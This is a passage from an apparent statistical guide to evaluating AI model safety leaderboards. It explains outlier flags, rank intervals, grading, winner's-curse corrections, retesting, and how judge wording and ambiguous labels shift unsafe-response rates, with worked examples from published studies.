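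With a margin of 2 points, any true rate between 8% and 12% counts as average. The 90% interval from 400 prompts extends 2.5 points each way, so no model can pass, even one that scores exactly 10%. With a margin of 3 points and the same 400 prompts, a model passes if it scores between about 9.5% and 10.5%, which a truly average model would do only 28% of the time. With the 2-point margin, a truly average model would need about 1,930 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing.

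The corrected scores give a more favourable answer because they use the other models' results. After correction, a model that scores exactly 10% has a 90% probability of a true rate between 8% and 12%. But that probability was already 68% before the test, because most models in the group are near the average. As with a pass mark, it is fairer to judge a model on its own results, so the ordinary equivalence test is the better choice.

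Evaluators could therefore sort models into at least four groups: above average, below average, shown to be near average, and undecided. With 400 prompts per model and a 2-point margin, every unflagged model in the example is undecided.

### The wrong side of the average

Many safety tables skip the tests and simply treat each model as better or worse than average according to its score. The chance that this puts a model on the wrong side is

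$$\frac{\arccos\sqrt{R}}{\pi}$$

The formula follows from the correlation between measured and true rates, which is $\sqrt{R}$. Two bell-curve quantities with this correlation behave like a random point's positions along two axes set at an angle of $\arccos\sqrt{R}$. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction. Its two positions have opposite signs only if it falls in one of two wedges, each as wide as the angle between the axes. Together, the wedges cover a share $\arccos\sqrt{R}/\pi$ of the full circle.

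The chance that a model is on the wrong side of the average is 50% at a reliability of 0, 25% at 0.5, 20% at 0.64, 15% at 0.8 and 10% at 0.9. About four of the 20 models in the example would therefore be on the wrong side. Most of them would have scores close to 10%, which is why the flags are much more trustworthy than the simple split.

Evaluators may prefer to label only the worst models, which changes the risk. He and colleagues give formulas for the accuracy of labeling any fixed share of a group. With R at 0.64, they imply:

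| Models labeled unsafe | Share of all models in the wrong group | Share of the labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worst half | 20% | 20% |
| Worst quarter | 16% | 32% |
| Worst tenth | 9% | 44% |

Labeling a smaller group of models produces fewer errors overall, because most models are well outside the group. But each label is less trustworthy, because many models just outside the group can land in it by bad luck. If an evaluator reported only the overall error rate, the worst-tenth label would look like the most accurate of the three.

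Studies of doctors found errors of about this size. Adams and colleagues examined what would happen if health plans labeled the cheapest quarter of doctors in each specialty "lower cost". They calculated the reliability of each doctor's cost score, which was below 0.7 for 59% of the doctors, and used it to estimate that 22% of doctors overall would get the wrong label.

For comparison, giving the lower-cost label to a random quarter of doctors would misclassify 37.5% of them. *Is Physician Cost Profiling Ready for Prime Time?* (Mehrotra, Adams and colleagues, 2010), a summary of the same research, reports results for several specialties. In cardiovascular surgery the overall error rate was 36%, hardly better than random. Two thirds of the surgeons labeled lower-cost were not actually lower-cost, compared with three quarters under random labeling. In internal medicine, half of the lower-cost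 labels were wrong. According to the summary, requiring a minimum number of cases doesn't guarantee reliability, since two doctors with more than 250 cases each could have very different reliabilities.

Quality scores produced a similar range of errors. Adams and Paddock (2016), in *Misclassification Risk of Tier-Based Physician Quality Performance Systems*, used Medicare claims to score 23,085 doctors in Florida and New York on their care for colorectal cancer, glaucoma and diabetes. They estimated reliabilities with a beta-binomial model and compared three systems for dividing doctors into two categories. The systems would misclassify between 4.5% and 25.7% of the doctors, depending on the system and the measure.

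A low overall error rate can hide a much higher one for a single category. One system misclassified at most 22.8% of the doctors on any measure, but its true negative rate was as low as 10.5%, meaning it correctly excluded only about one in ten of the doctors who didn't belong in the target category. This can happen when the target category is large and the system puts nearly everyone in it. *Can we accurately classify physicians as high vs low quality* (Healthcare Economist, 2016), which discusses the study, notes that reliability and misclassification are different measures. An evaluator who sorts models into "safe" and "unsafe" should estimate the error rate for each category separately, since an evaluator who passes nearly every model could have a low overall error rate and still miss most of the unsafe ones.

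### Twenty language models with no significant pair

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, ran a real test much like the invented example. The study tested 20 commercial models with Aymara AI, a tool that turns written safety policies into test prompts and grades the responses. Every model answered the same 250 prompts, 25 for each of ten safety domains, including misinformation, self-harm, privacy and professional advice. Contreras dropped 24 of the prompts because the AI judge had graded the responses to them inconsistently.

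The average share of safe responses ranged from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. An analysis of variance, which tests whether a group of averages differ by more than chance, found a significant difference among the models (p = 0.04). But Tukey's test, which compares every pair of models and corrects for the number of comparisons, found no significant difference between any two models. The correction is necessary because twenty models form 190 pairs, and nine or ten of those would appear significant by chance if all the models were equally safe.

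Surprisingly, a test with 226 prompts per model couldn't separate two models 34 points apart. Contreras attributes this to the sample size of "10 safety evaluations per model" and expects a larger evaluation to detect the differences. Those ten evaluations are domain averages. The analysis reduced each model's 226 graded responses to these ten averages and used the variation among them as its measure of noise.

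Most of that variation comes from differences in difficulty between domains, which add little noise to a comparison of models. The average safety score was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, so every model's ten scores were widely scattered, with a typical standard deviation of 25 points. But all the models were tested on the same ten domains, so a domain's difficulty largely cancels when they are compared, as it does with shared prompts.

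The published averages and standard deviations are enough to redo the test with each domain's average difficulty removed. The F statistic, the ratio of the observed variance between models to the variance expected from noise, rises from 1.68 to about 6.4. Reliability, which equals $1-1/F$, rises from 0.41 to 0.84.

Another option is to treat the ten domains as the only ones that matter, which leaves the limited number of prompts in each as the only source of noise. The published figures allow a rough estimate for this case too.

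| Variation treated as noise | Standard error of a model's average | Gap needed in Tukey's test | Significant pairs out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variation among a model's ten domain scores | 8.0 points | 41 points | 0 |
| Variation left after removing each domain's average difficulty | 4.1 points | 21 points | about 30 |
| Chance variation within the ten domains | 2.4 points | 12 points | about 85 |

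The unit of analysis therefore explains why no pair was significant. A larger evaluation would help only if it added domains. Chance variation within domains accounts for less than a tenth of the noise in the original analysis, so even with unlimited prompts in the same ten domains, a pair would need a gap of about 39 points to be significant under Tukey's test.

The choice between the other two analyses depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. If the ten domains are a sample of the many ways a model could be unsafe, a model's unusual strength or weakness in one of them is partly luck, and about 30 pairs differ significantly. If a customer cares only about these ten policies, that strength or weakness is part of what the customer wants to measure, and nearly half of the pairs differ significantly. Both recalculations are approximate because they ignore errors by the AI judge and assume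 about the same amount of noise in every domain, although the models' scores varied far more in some domains than in others.

The result is similar when each model is compared with the average instead of with every other model. With the original standard error of 8.0 points, the raw-score test separates only Command R from the average. With the 4.1-point standard error, it separates 12 of the 20 models, six safer than average and six less safe, and the corrected-interval test separates ten. The six safer models are two from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and Amazon's Nova Premier. They score between 83.1% and 86.2%, which is too close for the raw-score test to separate them from one another.

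## Ranking models and sorting them into grades

Flagging compares a model with the average, but most safety tables also rank the models. A rank is less certain than the score behind it, because it depends on every other model's score and because scores cluster in the middle of a table. If the example's scores have the spacing typical of a bell curve, the two middle models are about 0.3 points apart, or roughly one unsafe response in 400, while the two safest are about 1.1 points apart. The corrected interval for a model that scores exactly 10% extends 2.35 points each way, so its true rank could be anywhere from about 3rd to 18th. Even the model with the lowest score has slightly less than a 50% chance of really being the safest.

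Some scoring rules make the order depend even more on which other models are included. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) points out that an unrelated submission can move the other entries in a table sorted by mean rank. For example, if a safety table ranks twenty models within each hazard category and then averages the ranks, adding a twenty-first could make two of them swap places, although neither model has changed.

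### Telling two models apart

In the example, two models must differ by about 4.2 points for a test at the 5% level to separate them. Two randomly chosen models have scores that far apart 24% of the time, so the test separates about 46 of the 190 pairs. If the true rates follow a bell curve, only about one of those 46 is in the wrong order. A Bonferroni correction for 190 tests raises the required gap to 7.7 points, which only about five pairs exceed. Using the same prompts for every model also helps here. With the error correlation of 0.4 used earlier and the same observed spread, the test separates about 69 pairs before correction.

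A pair can also pass narrowly on a test that is too short to detect such a gap reliably. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, proposes a resolution ratio that shows this, for models tested on the same prompts:

$$q=\frac{N}{N^*},\qquad N^*=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

$N$ is the number of prompts, $\delta$ is the observed gap, and $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the prompt-by-prompt differences between the two models. $N^*$ is the number of prompts needed to detect a true gap of size $\delta$ four times out of five. A ratio of at least 1 means that the observed gap is at least 2.8 standard errors, whereas significance at the usual 5% level requires only 1.96.

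For the earlier pair of models at 8% and 12%, q is only 0.91 with shared prompts and a correlation of 0.5. With separate prompts, it is 0.45, so the test would need about 880 prompts per model instead of 400. Even 880 is optimistic, because with R at 0.64, a 4-point gap in scores corresponds on average to a true gap of about 2.6 points, which would take about 2,150 prompts per model.

Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair of models, q contains no more information than the p-value. It is easier to interpret, though. A low q doesn't mean the models are equal. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning with 10,042 questions, two models scored 0.46 points apart, with a p-value of 0.049 but a q of only about a half.

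Kotawala also found that three of five standard sample-size formulas and tools give half the correct $N^*$ if the user multiplies their result by one minus the correlation to allow for shared prompts. For models scoring 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

Real tables vary widely in how many pairs they can separate:

- On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that q was below 1 for four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten. Allowing for the grouping of questions by subject raised this to six.
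- On one board for time-series forecasting models, *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* could separate none of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten, even without a correction.
- *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models on about 160 shared accounting tasks, and 34 of the 36 pairs still differed significantly after a correction for the false discovery rate. Both exceptions were neighbours in the table.

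The accounting test has far fewer questions than MMLU-Pro but separates more of its pairs, partly because its count includes models far apart in the table. In *CESBench*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 380 questions about the security of cryptographic devices, which measure expertise rather than unsafe responses. Overall scores ranged from 54.4% to 83.6%. If the scores were evenly spaced over this range, with the noise typical of 380 right-or-wrong questions that every model answered, a Bonferroni-corrected test would separate only models three or more places apart, or 36 of the 55 pairs.

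### Rank intervals

A rank interval gives the best and worst positions that a model could plausibly have. An evaluator can construct one from pairwise tests:

1. Test every pair of models for a difference in unsafe rate.
2. Correct the results for the number of tests.
3. For each model, count the models that are significantly safer. Its best possible rank is one more than this count.
4. Count the models that are significantly less safe, and subtract this from the total number of models to get its worst possible rank.

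Suppose five models each answer a separate set of 400 prompts, and six of the ten pairs differ at the 5% level before correction. Four of those six still differ after Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by ten, the next smallest with 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Significantly safer models | Significantly less safe models | Rank interval |
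|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (5%) | none | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| B | 32 (8%) | none | E | 1 to 4 |
| C | 36 (9%) | none | E | 1 to 4 |
| D | 44 (11%) | A | none | 2 to 5 |
| E | 64 (16%) | A, B, C | none | 4 to 5 |

Three models could be the safest, even though A has just over half as many unsafe responses as C. The table's 95% confidence level applies to all five intervals jointly. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) corrects each model's comparisons separately, so its 95% applies to one interval at a time. With that correction, E's interval would contain only 5th place, while D's would still extend to 5th.

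*Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 1998) is the classic demonstration of how wide rank intervals can be. It examined 52 British clinics that had carried out 25,730 treatments in a year. Their live birth rates, adjusted for patient mix, ranged from 4.9% to 23.7%. For each clinic, Marshall and Spiegelhalter drew a plausible true rate from a bell curve around its estimated rate, then ranked the 52 draws. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of each clinic's simulated ranks as its interval.

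Eighteen clinics differed significantly from the national average, and all could be placed confidently in the top or bottom half of the table. But only five could be placed confidently in the top quarter and one in the bottom quarter. Bourne Hall, one of the largest clinics with 1,315 treatments, ranked 25th from the bottom with an interval from 15th to 36th. Southmead General, with only 82 treatments, ranked sixth from the top, but its interval extended into the bottom half.

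Ranks also changed a lot from year to year. Sheffield Fertility Centre fell 22 places after its birth rate dropped by 4.2 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant. A safety table could likewise lead to news reports that a model has fallen from 5th to 12th when the change in its score is not statistically significant. In the middle of the example's table, a change of 2 points, or eight unsafe responses, is enough to move a model about six places.

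Simulated ranks can give false confidence when models are tied. Neuhof and Benjamini tested intervals made by re-ranking the models on bootstrap samples. These intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. Intervals from pairwise tests contained the true ranks at least 98% of the time in both cases. The bootstrap fails when models are tied because chance gaps in the original scores carry over to every sample.

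*SOTA or Luck?* reduces this problem by drawing fewer tasks in each sample than the test contains, so that the new sampling noise is much larger than the score gaps carried over from the original results. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders each came first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-placed model did so in 26%. The method puts 13 of the 173 models in the leading tier.

### Ranks on new hazards

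Neuhof and Benjamini also address uncertainty about how a model would rank on a kind of task that isn't in the benchmark, which a customer may want to know. Their method first constructs a rank interval for the model on each existing task. The final interval runs from a low quantile of the lower limits to a high quantile of the upper limits. With ten hazard categories and a 50% error allowance at this stage, it would run from the second-smallest lower limit to the second-largest upper limit.

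This interval describes how much a model's rank varies between tasks, so adding tasks doesn't narrow it toward a single rank. A model that always ranks 8th and a model that alternates between 2nd and 14th can have the same average rank but very different intervals. The guarantee can be weak. In a demonstration with 44 models and 51 datasets, Neuhof and Benjamini allowed a 5% error for each dataset and 50% for the combination, so the interval is guaranteed to contain a model's rank on a new dataset only 45% of the time. The method also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. Benchmark designers choose hazard categories deliberately, so the next hazard to cause concern may be unlike any of them.

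### Reading a leaderboard before the test is finished

Evaluators often look at results as they arrive and stop when the order seems clear. Each look is another chance for a false result. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the standings 200 times. Rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of the runs, depending on the method.

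A rank confidence sequence stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. For each ordered pair of models, the method tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets a fixed share of their current money on the first model outperforming the second on the next prompt. If the share is 25%, the gambler's money grows by 25% when only the second model gives an unsafe response, shrinks by 25% when only the first does, and otherwise stays the same. If the first model isn't really safer, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 units is therefore strong evidence that the first model is safer, even if the evaluator checks after every prompt. The best share depends on the unknown gap between the models, so the method averages the money of gamblers who bet different shares.

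To rank several models, the method starts with every possible ordering, including ties. If an ordering is true, certain gamblers are betting on false claims. The method permanently rejects the ordering if those gamblers' average wealth reaches 20 units. A model's rank interval covers its positions in all the remaining orderings. Three models have 13 possible orderings and eight have 545,835, so larger tables need computational shortcuts.

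This approach can reduce the amount of testing, since an evaluator can drop a model as soon as it's clear from the data whether it belongs in the top three. Khosravi and Huo report that their method loses little statistical power. With a single planned look halfway through a test, it separated about as many pairs of models as the strongest conventional procedure. But all models must answer the same prompts, and the evaluator must fix the list of models in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover a public leaderboard that keeps adding new models.

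### Grades

Rank intervals show how uncertain a ranking is, but they are hard to read when most of them overlap. An evaluator can instead sort the models into a few grades without ranking the models within each grade. The difficulty is deciding how many grades the data support.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) developed a method for this in *A Discrimination Report Card*, a study of racial discrimination by large American employers. They sent each company up to 1,000 fictitious job applications under distinctively Black or distinctively white names and recorded how often it contacted the applicants. On average, the 97 companies in the analysis favoured white names by about 10%. The standard error for a single company was also about 10 percentage points, so a plain ranking would have been mostly noise.

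The method treats each pair of companies as a bet. Putting the pair in the right order earns $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, and putting it in the wrong order costs 1. Giving both companies the same grade earns nothing and costs nothing. If $\pi$ is the probability that a proposed order is right, given all the data, the bet is worth taking when $\lambda\pi-(1-\pi)>0$, or

$$\pi>\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

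Kline and colleagues chose a $\lambda$ of 0.25, which counts a wrong order four times as heavily as a correct one and so requires 80% certainty to grade one company above another. With a $\lambda$ of 1, any probability above 50% is enough, and every company normally gets its own grade. With a $\lambda$ of 0, all companies share one grade.

The pairwise decisions can contradict each other. Suppose three companies have estimates of 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the outer two are in the right order is 92%, which is high enough to give them different grades. For each neighbouring pair it is 76%, which is too low. But if the middle company shares a grade with both others, all three must have the same grade. The method therefore searches for the consistent set of grades with the highest expected total across all pairs. Here that means two grades, with the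 middle company in either one.

Kline and colleagues measure how reliable the grades are with a discordance rate, the expected share of all pairs of companies that the grades put in the wrong order. Their data supported three grades. Companies with the worst grade favoured white applicants by 24% on average, compared with 3% for those with the best grade, but the grades explained only about 19% of the variation between companies. Adding information about each company's industry increased this to 47% and supported four grades, with a discordance rate of 5.2%. As with the grouping of AI models, the grades become more precise because each company is judged partly by others like it. Mistakes matter because the later version, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), names the companies.

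The 20 models in the example can be sorted into three grades at the same 80% certainty. If their scores have the typical spacing of a bell curve, the best grade contains four models, the middle twelve and the worst four. About 7% of pairs would be in the wrong order, compared with about 20% for a full ranking. At 95% certainty, all 20 models would share one grade.

The discordance rate makes report cards with few grades look more accurate than they are, because a pair of models with the same grade never counts as a mistake. In the example, about 12% of the pairs with different grades are in the wrong order. The figure is only about 1% for pairs with one model in the best grade and one in the worst, so a customer choosing between two grades needs the rate for those two grades.

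Grades also exaggerate small differences at their boundaries. In the example, the last model in the best grade scores about 7.7% and the first in the middle grade about 8.1%. The probability that these two are in the right order is only 57%. Publishing the corrected scores and their intervals next to the grades, as Kline and colleagues do, lets readers see such cases.

### The winner's exaggeration

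Shrinkage corrects for the winner's curse, the exaggeration in the top score, by assuming a distribution of true rates. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates the exaggeration without that assumption. Its method repeatedly draws a sample of the test's tasks, finds the top-scoring model on that sample, and measures how far its score there exceeds its score on the full test. It then scales the average excess to the size of the full test.

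The leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified were exaggerated by an estimated 0.9 points, which is more than the 0.8 points by which the median new record in 2025 beat the previous one. To test its correction, *SOTA or Luck?* split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, using one half to choose a winner and the other to score it. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It applies to a position in the table rather than a particular model, so a leader that is far ahead may need a different correction from one that barely leads.

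A lab can create the same exaggeration before its model reaches the table by testing many variants privately and publishing the best. If $k$ variants have the same true rate, the best score will be better than that rate by an average of

$$SE\times\sqrt{1-\rho}\times e_k$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the variants' errors and $e_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard bell curve. The next table applies this to variants with a true rate of 10%, each tested on 400 prompts.

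| Correlation between variants' errors | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| 0.46 | 9.1% | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.1% |

The 27 comes from earlier research, cited in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), which showed that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before a release and published the best. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a lab tested or how correlated they are, so Yang and Chen calculate, for each assumed minimum correlation, how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. The resulting curve shows how much a claim depends on what the lab hasn't disclosed.

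Yang and Chen found the correlations of 0.46 and 0.90 in the same family of related models. The correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 for the ranked score, which was the simple average of two tests of very different lengths. The shorter test, GSM8K, had less than a tenth of the questions but contributed 91% of the noise, and the models' errors on it were much less alike. The ranked score's correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the longer test as the random sample. A safety score that gives equal weight to large and small hazard categories could have a similar problem, since luck in the smallest categories would contribute most to the exaggeration.

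A lack of statistical support is often a bigger weakness in a leaderboard claim than hidden selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one model was better than the one ranked just below it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of capability scores. Of these, 391 lacked statistical support even assuming no hidden variants had been tested. One of the other three would lose its support if the lab had tested three or more variants, and support for the first-place claim depended on how similar the hidden variants were.

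Choosing the best-scoring variant can also bring a real improvement when the variants differ in safety. Yang and Chen's test checks whether at least one of a lab's variants is truly better than the competitor, so a positive result doesn't prove that the published variant is better. Their guarantee doesn't cover labs that use benchmark results to create the next variant. To avoid an exaggerated score, a lab can choose a variant using one set of prompts and publish that variant's score on another.

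## Checking whether an outlier persists

A flag or grade from a single test depends partly on which prompts, responses and judge the evaluator happened to use. To find out how much, the evaluator has to change some of these and test the models again. A persistent outlier is a model that stays on the same side of the group average, by more than noise would explain, when retested this way.

To check whether an outlier persists, an evaluator can repeat the test with new prompts, new responses, a different judge, a different benchmark or a different set-up, listed roughly in order of difficulty. The set-up is the software around the model and the form in which it receives the questions. New prompts change little except the chance variation in the model's score, but a new benchmark or set-up may measure a different kind of behavior, so a model can stop being an outlier even though the first result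 was right. Before each repeat, the evaluator should write down which result would count as persistence, because it is too easy to explain away an unwelcome result afterwards.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose the evaluator takes the example model that scored 15% and gives it 400 new prompts. Its score will probably fall, because the bad luck that probably raised the first score doesn't carry over to new prompts. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. On average, the second score will be

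$$\text{average}+r\times(\text{first score}-\text{average})$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the models' scores in the two rounds. With new prompts, $r$ equals the reliability R of 0.64, so the second score should average 13.2%, the same as the model's corrected score. The actual second score can be well above or below this. The true rate has a standard deviation of 1.2 points around 13.2%, and the new test adds noise of 1.5 points, which together make $\sqrt{1.44+2.25}=1.9$ points. The second score will therefore be between about 9.4% and 17.0% in 95% of cases.

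Regression to the mean can make a useless patch look effective. If the developer responds to the 15% score with such a patch and asks for a retest, the score will fall by 1.8 points on average. The safest models in the table will seem to get worse for the same reason. To find out whether a patch works, the evaluator should test the old and new versions on the same fresh prompts.

The group average should also be measured again. If the new prompts are harder than the old ones, every model's unsafe rate will rise, and an evaluator who retests only the outlier could wrongly conclude that it is still unusually unsafe. The second round should therefore include all 20 models, or at least the outlier and a good sample of the others.

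### Why two flags are too much to ask

A rule that calls a model a persistent outlier only if the raw-score test flags it in both rounds misses many real outliers. After the first round, the model that scored 15% has a more than 99% probability of having a true rate above the average. But its second score should average 13.2%, just above the test's 12.9% threshold, so the test flags it again only about 55% of the time.

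Suppose the model scores 12% in the second round. Under the two-flag rule, it does not count as a persistent outlier, but the evidence that it is less safe than average has become slightly stronger. The two rounds average 13.5%, and with 800 prompts the reliability is 0.78, so the corrected score is 12.7% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The probability that the true rate is above 10% rises from 99.6% to 99.8%. Any second-round score above about 11.4% would raise this probability.

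Pooling the rounds into one test on all 800 prompts is better. The next table compares the rules for the whole group of 20 models. Strict pooling uses a threshold that gives exactly as many false alarms as the two-flag rule when all the models are equal.

| Rule | Models flagged in the example | Models flagged if all are equally safe | Chance that the 15% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in both rounds, on the same side | 2.1 | 0.025 | 55% |
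| Both rounds pooled, 5% level | 7.2 | 1.0 | 98% |
| Both rounds pooled, strict threshold | 2.6 | 0.025 | 76% |

The advantage of the two-flag rule is that two flags in the same direction seldom arise by chance. A model with an average true rate has a 5% chance of a first flag and a 2.5% chance of a second on the same side, so the chance of both is one in 800. If all 20 models were equally safe, about one table in 40 would include a model with two such flags. A model with two flags is therefore very likely a real outlier, but a model with a single flag may well be one too.

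The pooled raw score still contains part of the winner's curse. For the 15% model, it should average 14.1%, which is almost a percentage point too high. Shrinking it using the reliability for 800 prompts brings it back to 13.2%. The score from the second round alone doesn't need this correction.

If the evaluator wants to test the second round separately, perhaps because another organisation runs it, that round should use more prompts than the first. The 15% model would pass about 80% of the time with 960 new prompts and 89% with 1,600. For a repeat with new prompts, a sensible rule to set in advance is that the corrected 95% interval from all the data must exclude the average.

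### New responses to the same prompts

Collecting new responses to the old prompts takes less work, but the result is easy to misread because any bad luck in the choice of prompts stays in the score. If half of the noise in the example comes from prompts and half from responses, $r$ rises from 0.64 to 0.82, and the 15% model should score about 14.1% on a rerun. A rerun that closely matches the first result is therefore weak evidence that the outlier persists.

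Reruns are more useful for checking that the model is still the same. Developers and hosting companies can change a model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 16 hosted models a second time, using 500 prompts for each. For one model, the labels differed from those two months earlier on 33.6% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Ordinary variation would have changed about 2%, so the company had probably changed something. If an outlier disappears between two rounds several months apart, the evaluator should rule out such a change before attributing the disappearance to chance.

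The amount of ordinary variation to allow depends on the judge. In the same study, repeated collections from a model disagreed on a median of 2.8% of the prompts in Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, but on 25% of those in TruthfulQA. The Do-Not-Answer judge is a trained classifier. The TruthfulQA judge measures how similar a response is to reference answers and applies a cut-off, so a small change of wording can flip the label. Many of these flips cancel out in the overall rate. In the example, where half the noise comes from the responses, two runs on the same 400 prompts should differ by less than about 3 points in 95% of cases. The evaluator can set that limit beforehand and investigate any larger change.

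### Another judge

Changing the judge can move a model's unsafe rate by much more than sampling noise does. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured this by varying only the judge's instructions. Six models each gave one response to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, and one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled all the responses under 12 different sets of instructions. Half of the sets told the judge to check each claim in a response separately, and half asked for a single overall verdict. Each version came with and without an expert persona for the judge, and each of the four combinations had three wordings that were meant to be equivalent.

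The judge labeled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the instructions it was given. The range averaged 13.4 percentage points across the six models. Most of this variation came from the wording, because results from even the three supposedly equivalent versions of an instruction could differ by 10.8 points for the average model. One of the three was consistently the strictest, although it added no requirements.

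The order of the models was much more stable than their rates. Zhang compared the rankings from every two sets of instructions using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.89, with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.96. Six models form 15 pairs, so two sets of instructions disagreed, on average, about the order of slightly less than one pair.

The disagreements were mostly in the middle of the table. To see how secure each pair's order was, Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often the order reversed, meaning that at least two of the 12 instructions ranked the pair differently. This happened in 83.6% of the resamples for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 67.9% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The criterion is demanding, since one instruction that differs from the other 11 is enough to count as a reversal. DeepSeek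 V3 had the highest rate under all 12 instructions, and its position was secure. MiniMax M2 had the lowest rate under every instruction, apart from one tie with GPT-4.1, but the order of these two models reversed in 51.5% of the resamples, so Zhang's description of MiniMax M2 as stably the safest is only partly right.

To check whether an outlier persists, comparing a model with the group average is more relevant than looking at its rank. In the published rates, DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 were above the six-model average under all 12 instructions, while GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 were always below it. Kimi K2.5 crossed the average once. An evaluator could fairly call DeepSeek V3 an outlier with any of these judges, since it was 7.6 to 19.9 points above the average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 isn't an outlier in either direction, because it was safer than average under four instructions and less safe under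 eight.

The study has no human labels, so it can't show which instructions are the most accurate. The judge was also one of the models under test. The result may depend heavily on copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. The share of harmful labels on them varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. An evaluator who finds that an outlier depends on the judge should first check whether it still does without the copyright requests.

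Switching to a different judge model probably adds to the instability. When Zhang divided the 12 instructions among three judge models, the average tau fell to 0.74. It isn't clear how much of the drop came from the judges, because one of them, GLM-5, received all the strictest wordings. Anand's comparison of judges from different model families also suggests that switching judges adds instability. Before the repeat, the evaluator should choose several judges from different developers and require the tested model to stay on the same side of the average under each one.

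### Ambiguous labels

Even with the same judge and the same labels, the models' ranking can depend on how the evaluator counts ambiguous responses. Suppose 10% of model A's responses are harmful, 60% ambiguous and 30% safe, while model B's are 25% harmful, 10% ambiguous and 65% safe. If ambiguous responses count as safe, A's unsafe rate is 10% and B's is 25%. If they count as unsafe, A's is 70% and B's is 35%. If the evaluator leaves them out, the two models are nearly tied, at 25% and 28%.

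Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found that this matters a great deal for small language models. They tested 26 models with between 124 million and 4 billion parameters, and the judge could label a response harmful, safe or ambiguous. They then recalculated the rankings with the ambiguous responses counted as harmful, as safe, as something in between, or not at all. For 16 of the models they had labels from two judges:

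| Benchmark | Judge | Ambiguous labels | Average distance between a model's best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | GPT-4o | 55% | 7.4 places |
| HarmBench | Llama 3.1 405B | 47% | 4.5 places |
| Simple Safety Tests | GPT-4o | 6% | 0.8 places |
| Simple Safety Tests | Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 1.2 places |

On HarmBench, the two judges gave opposite labels, one harmful and one safe, to only 4% of responses. Most of their disagreements were about whether a response was ambiguous. On Simple Safety Tests, which has 100 short, obviously unsafe prompts, they gave opposite labels to 11% of responses, but the ranks barely changed because so few labels were ambiguous.

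Many of the ambiguous responses seem to come from models that aren't capable enough to answer the prompt. Shaik and colleagues found more ambiguous labels where responses were less fluent and less related to the request, and fewer for models trained to follow instructions. A model that answers a request for bomb-making instructions with nonsense has done no harm, so the response shouldn't count as unsafe. But it doesn't show that the model is cautious, because a more capable version might comply. Larger models get far fewer ambiguous labels, so this is less of a problem for frontier models. For small models, evaluators should accept an outlier only if it stays on the same side of the average whether ambiguous responses count as safe or unsafe.

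### Another benchmark

A repeat on another benchmark is informative only if the two benchmarks measure the same thing, and their names are a poor guide to whether they do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for groups of related benchmarks among the eight in their study. They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden traits that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. The 134 models with complete results differed mainly in three ways:

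| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation between the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | 0.89 for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench; −0.67 to −0.77 for either of them with OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | 0.52 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 |

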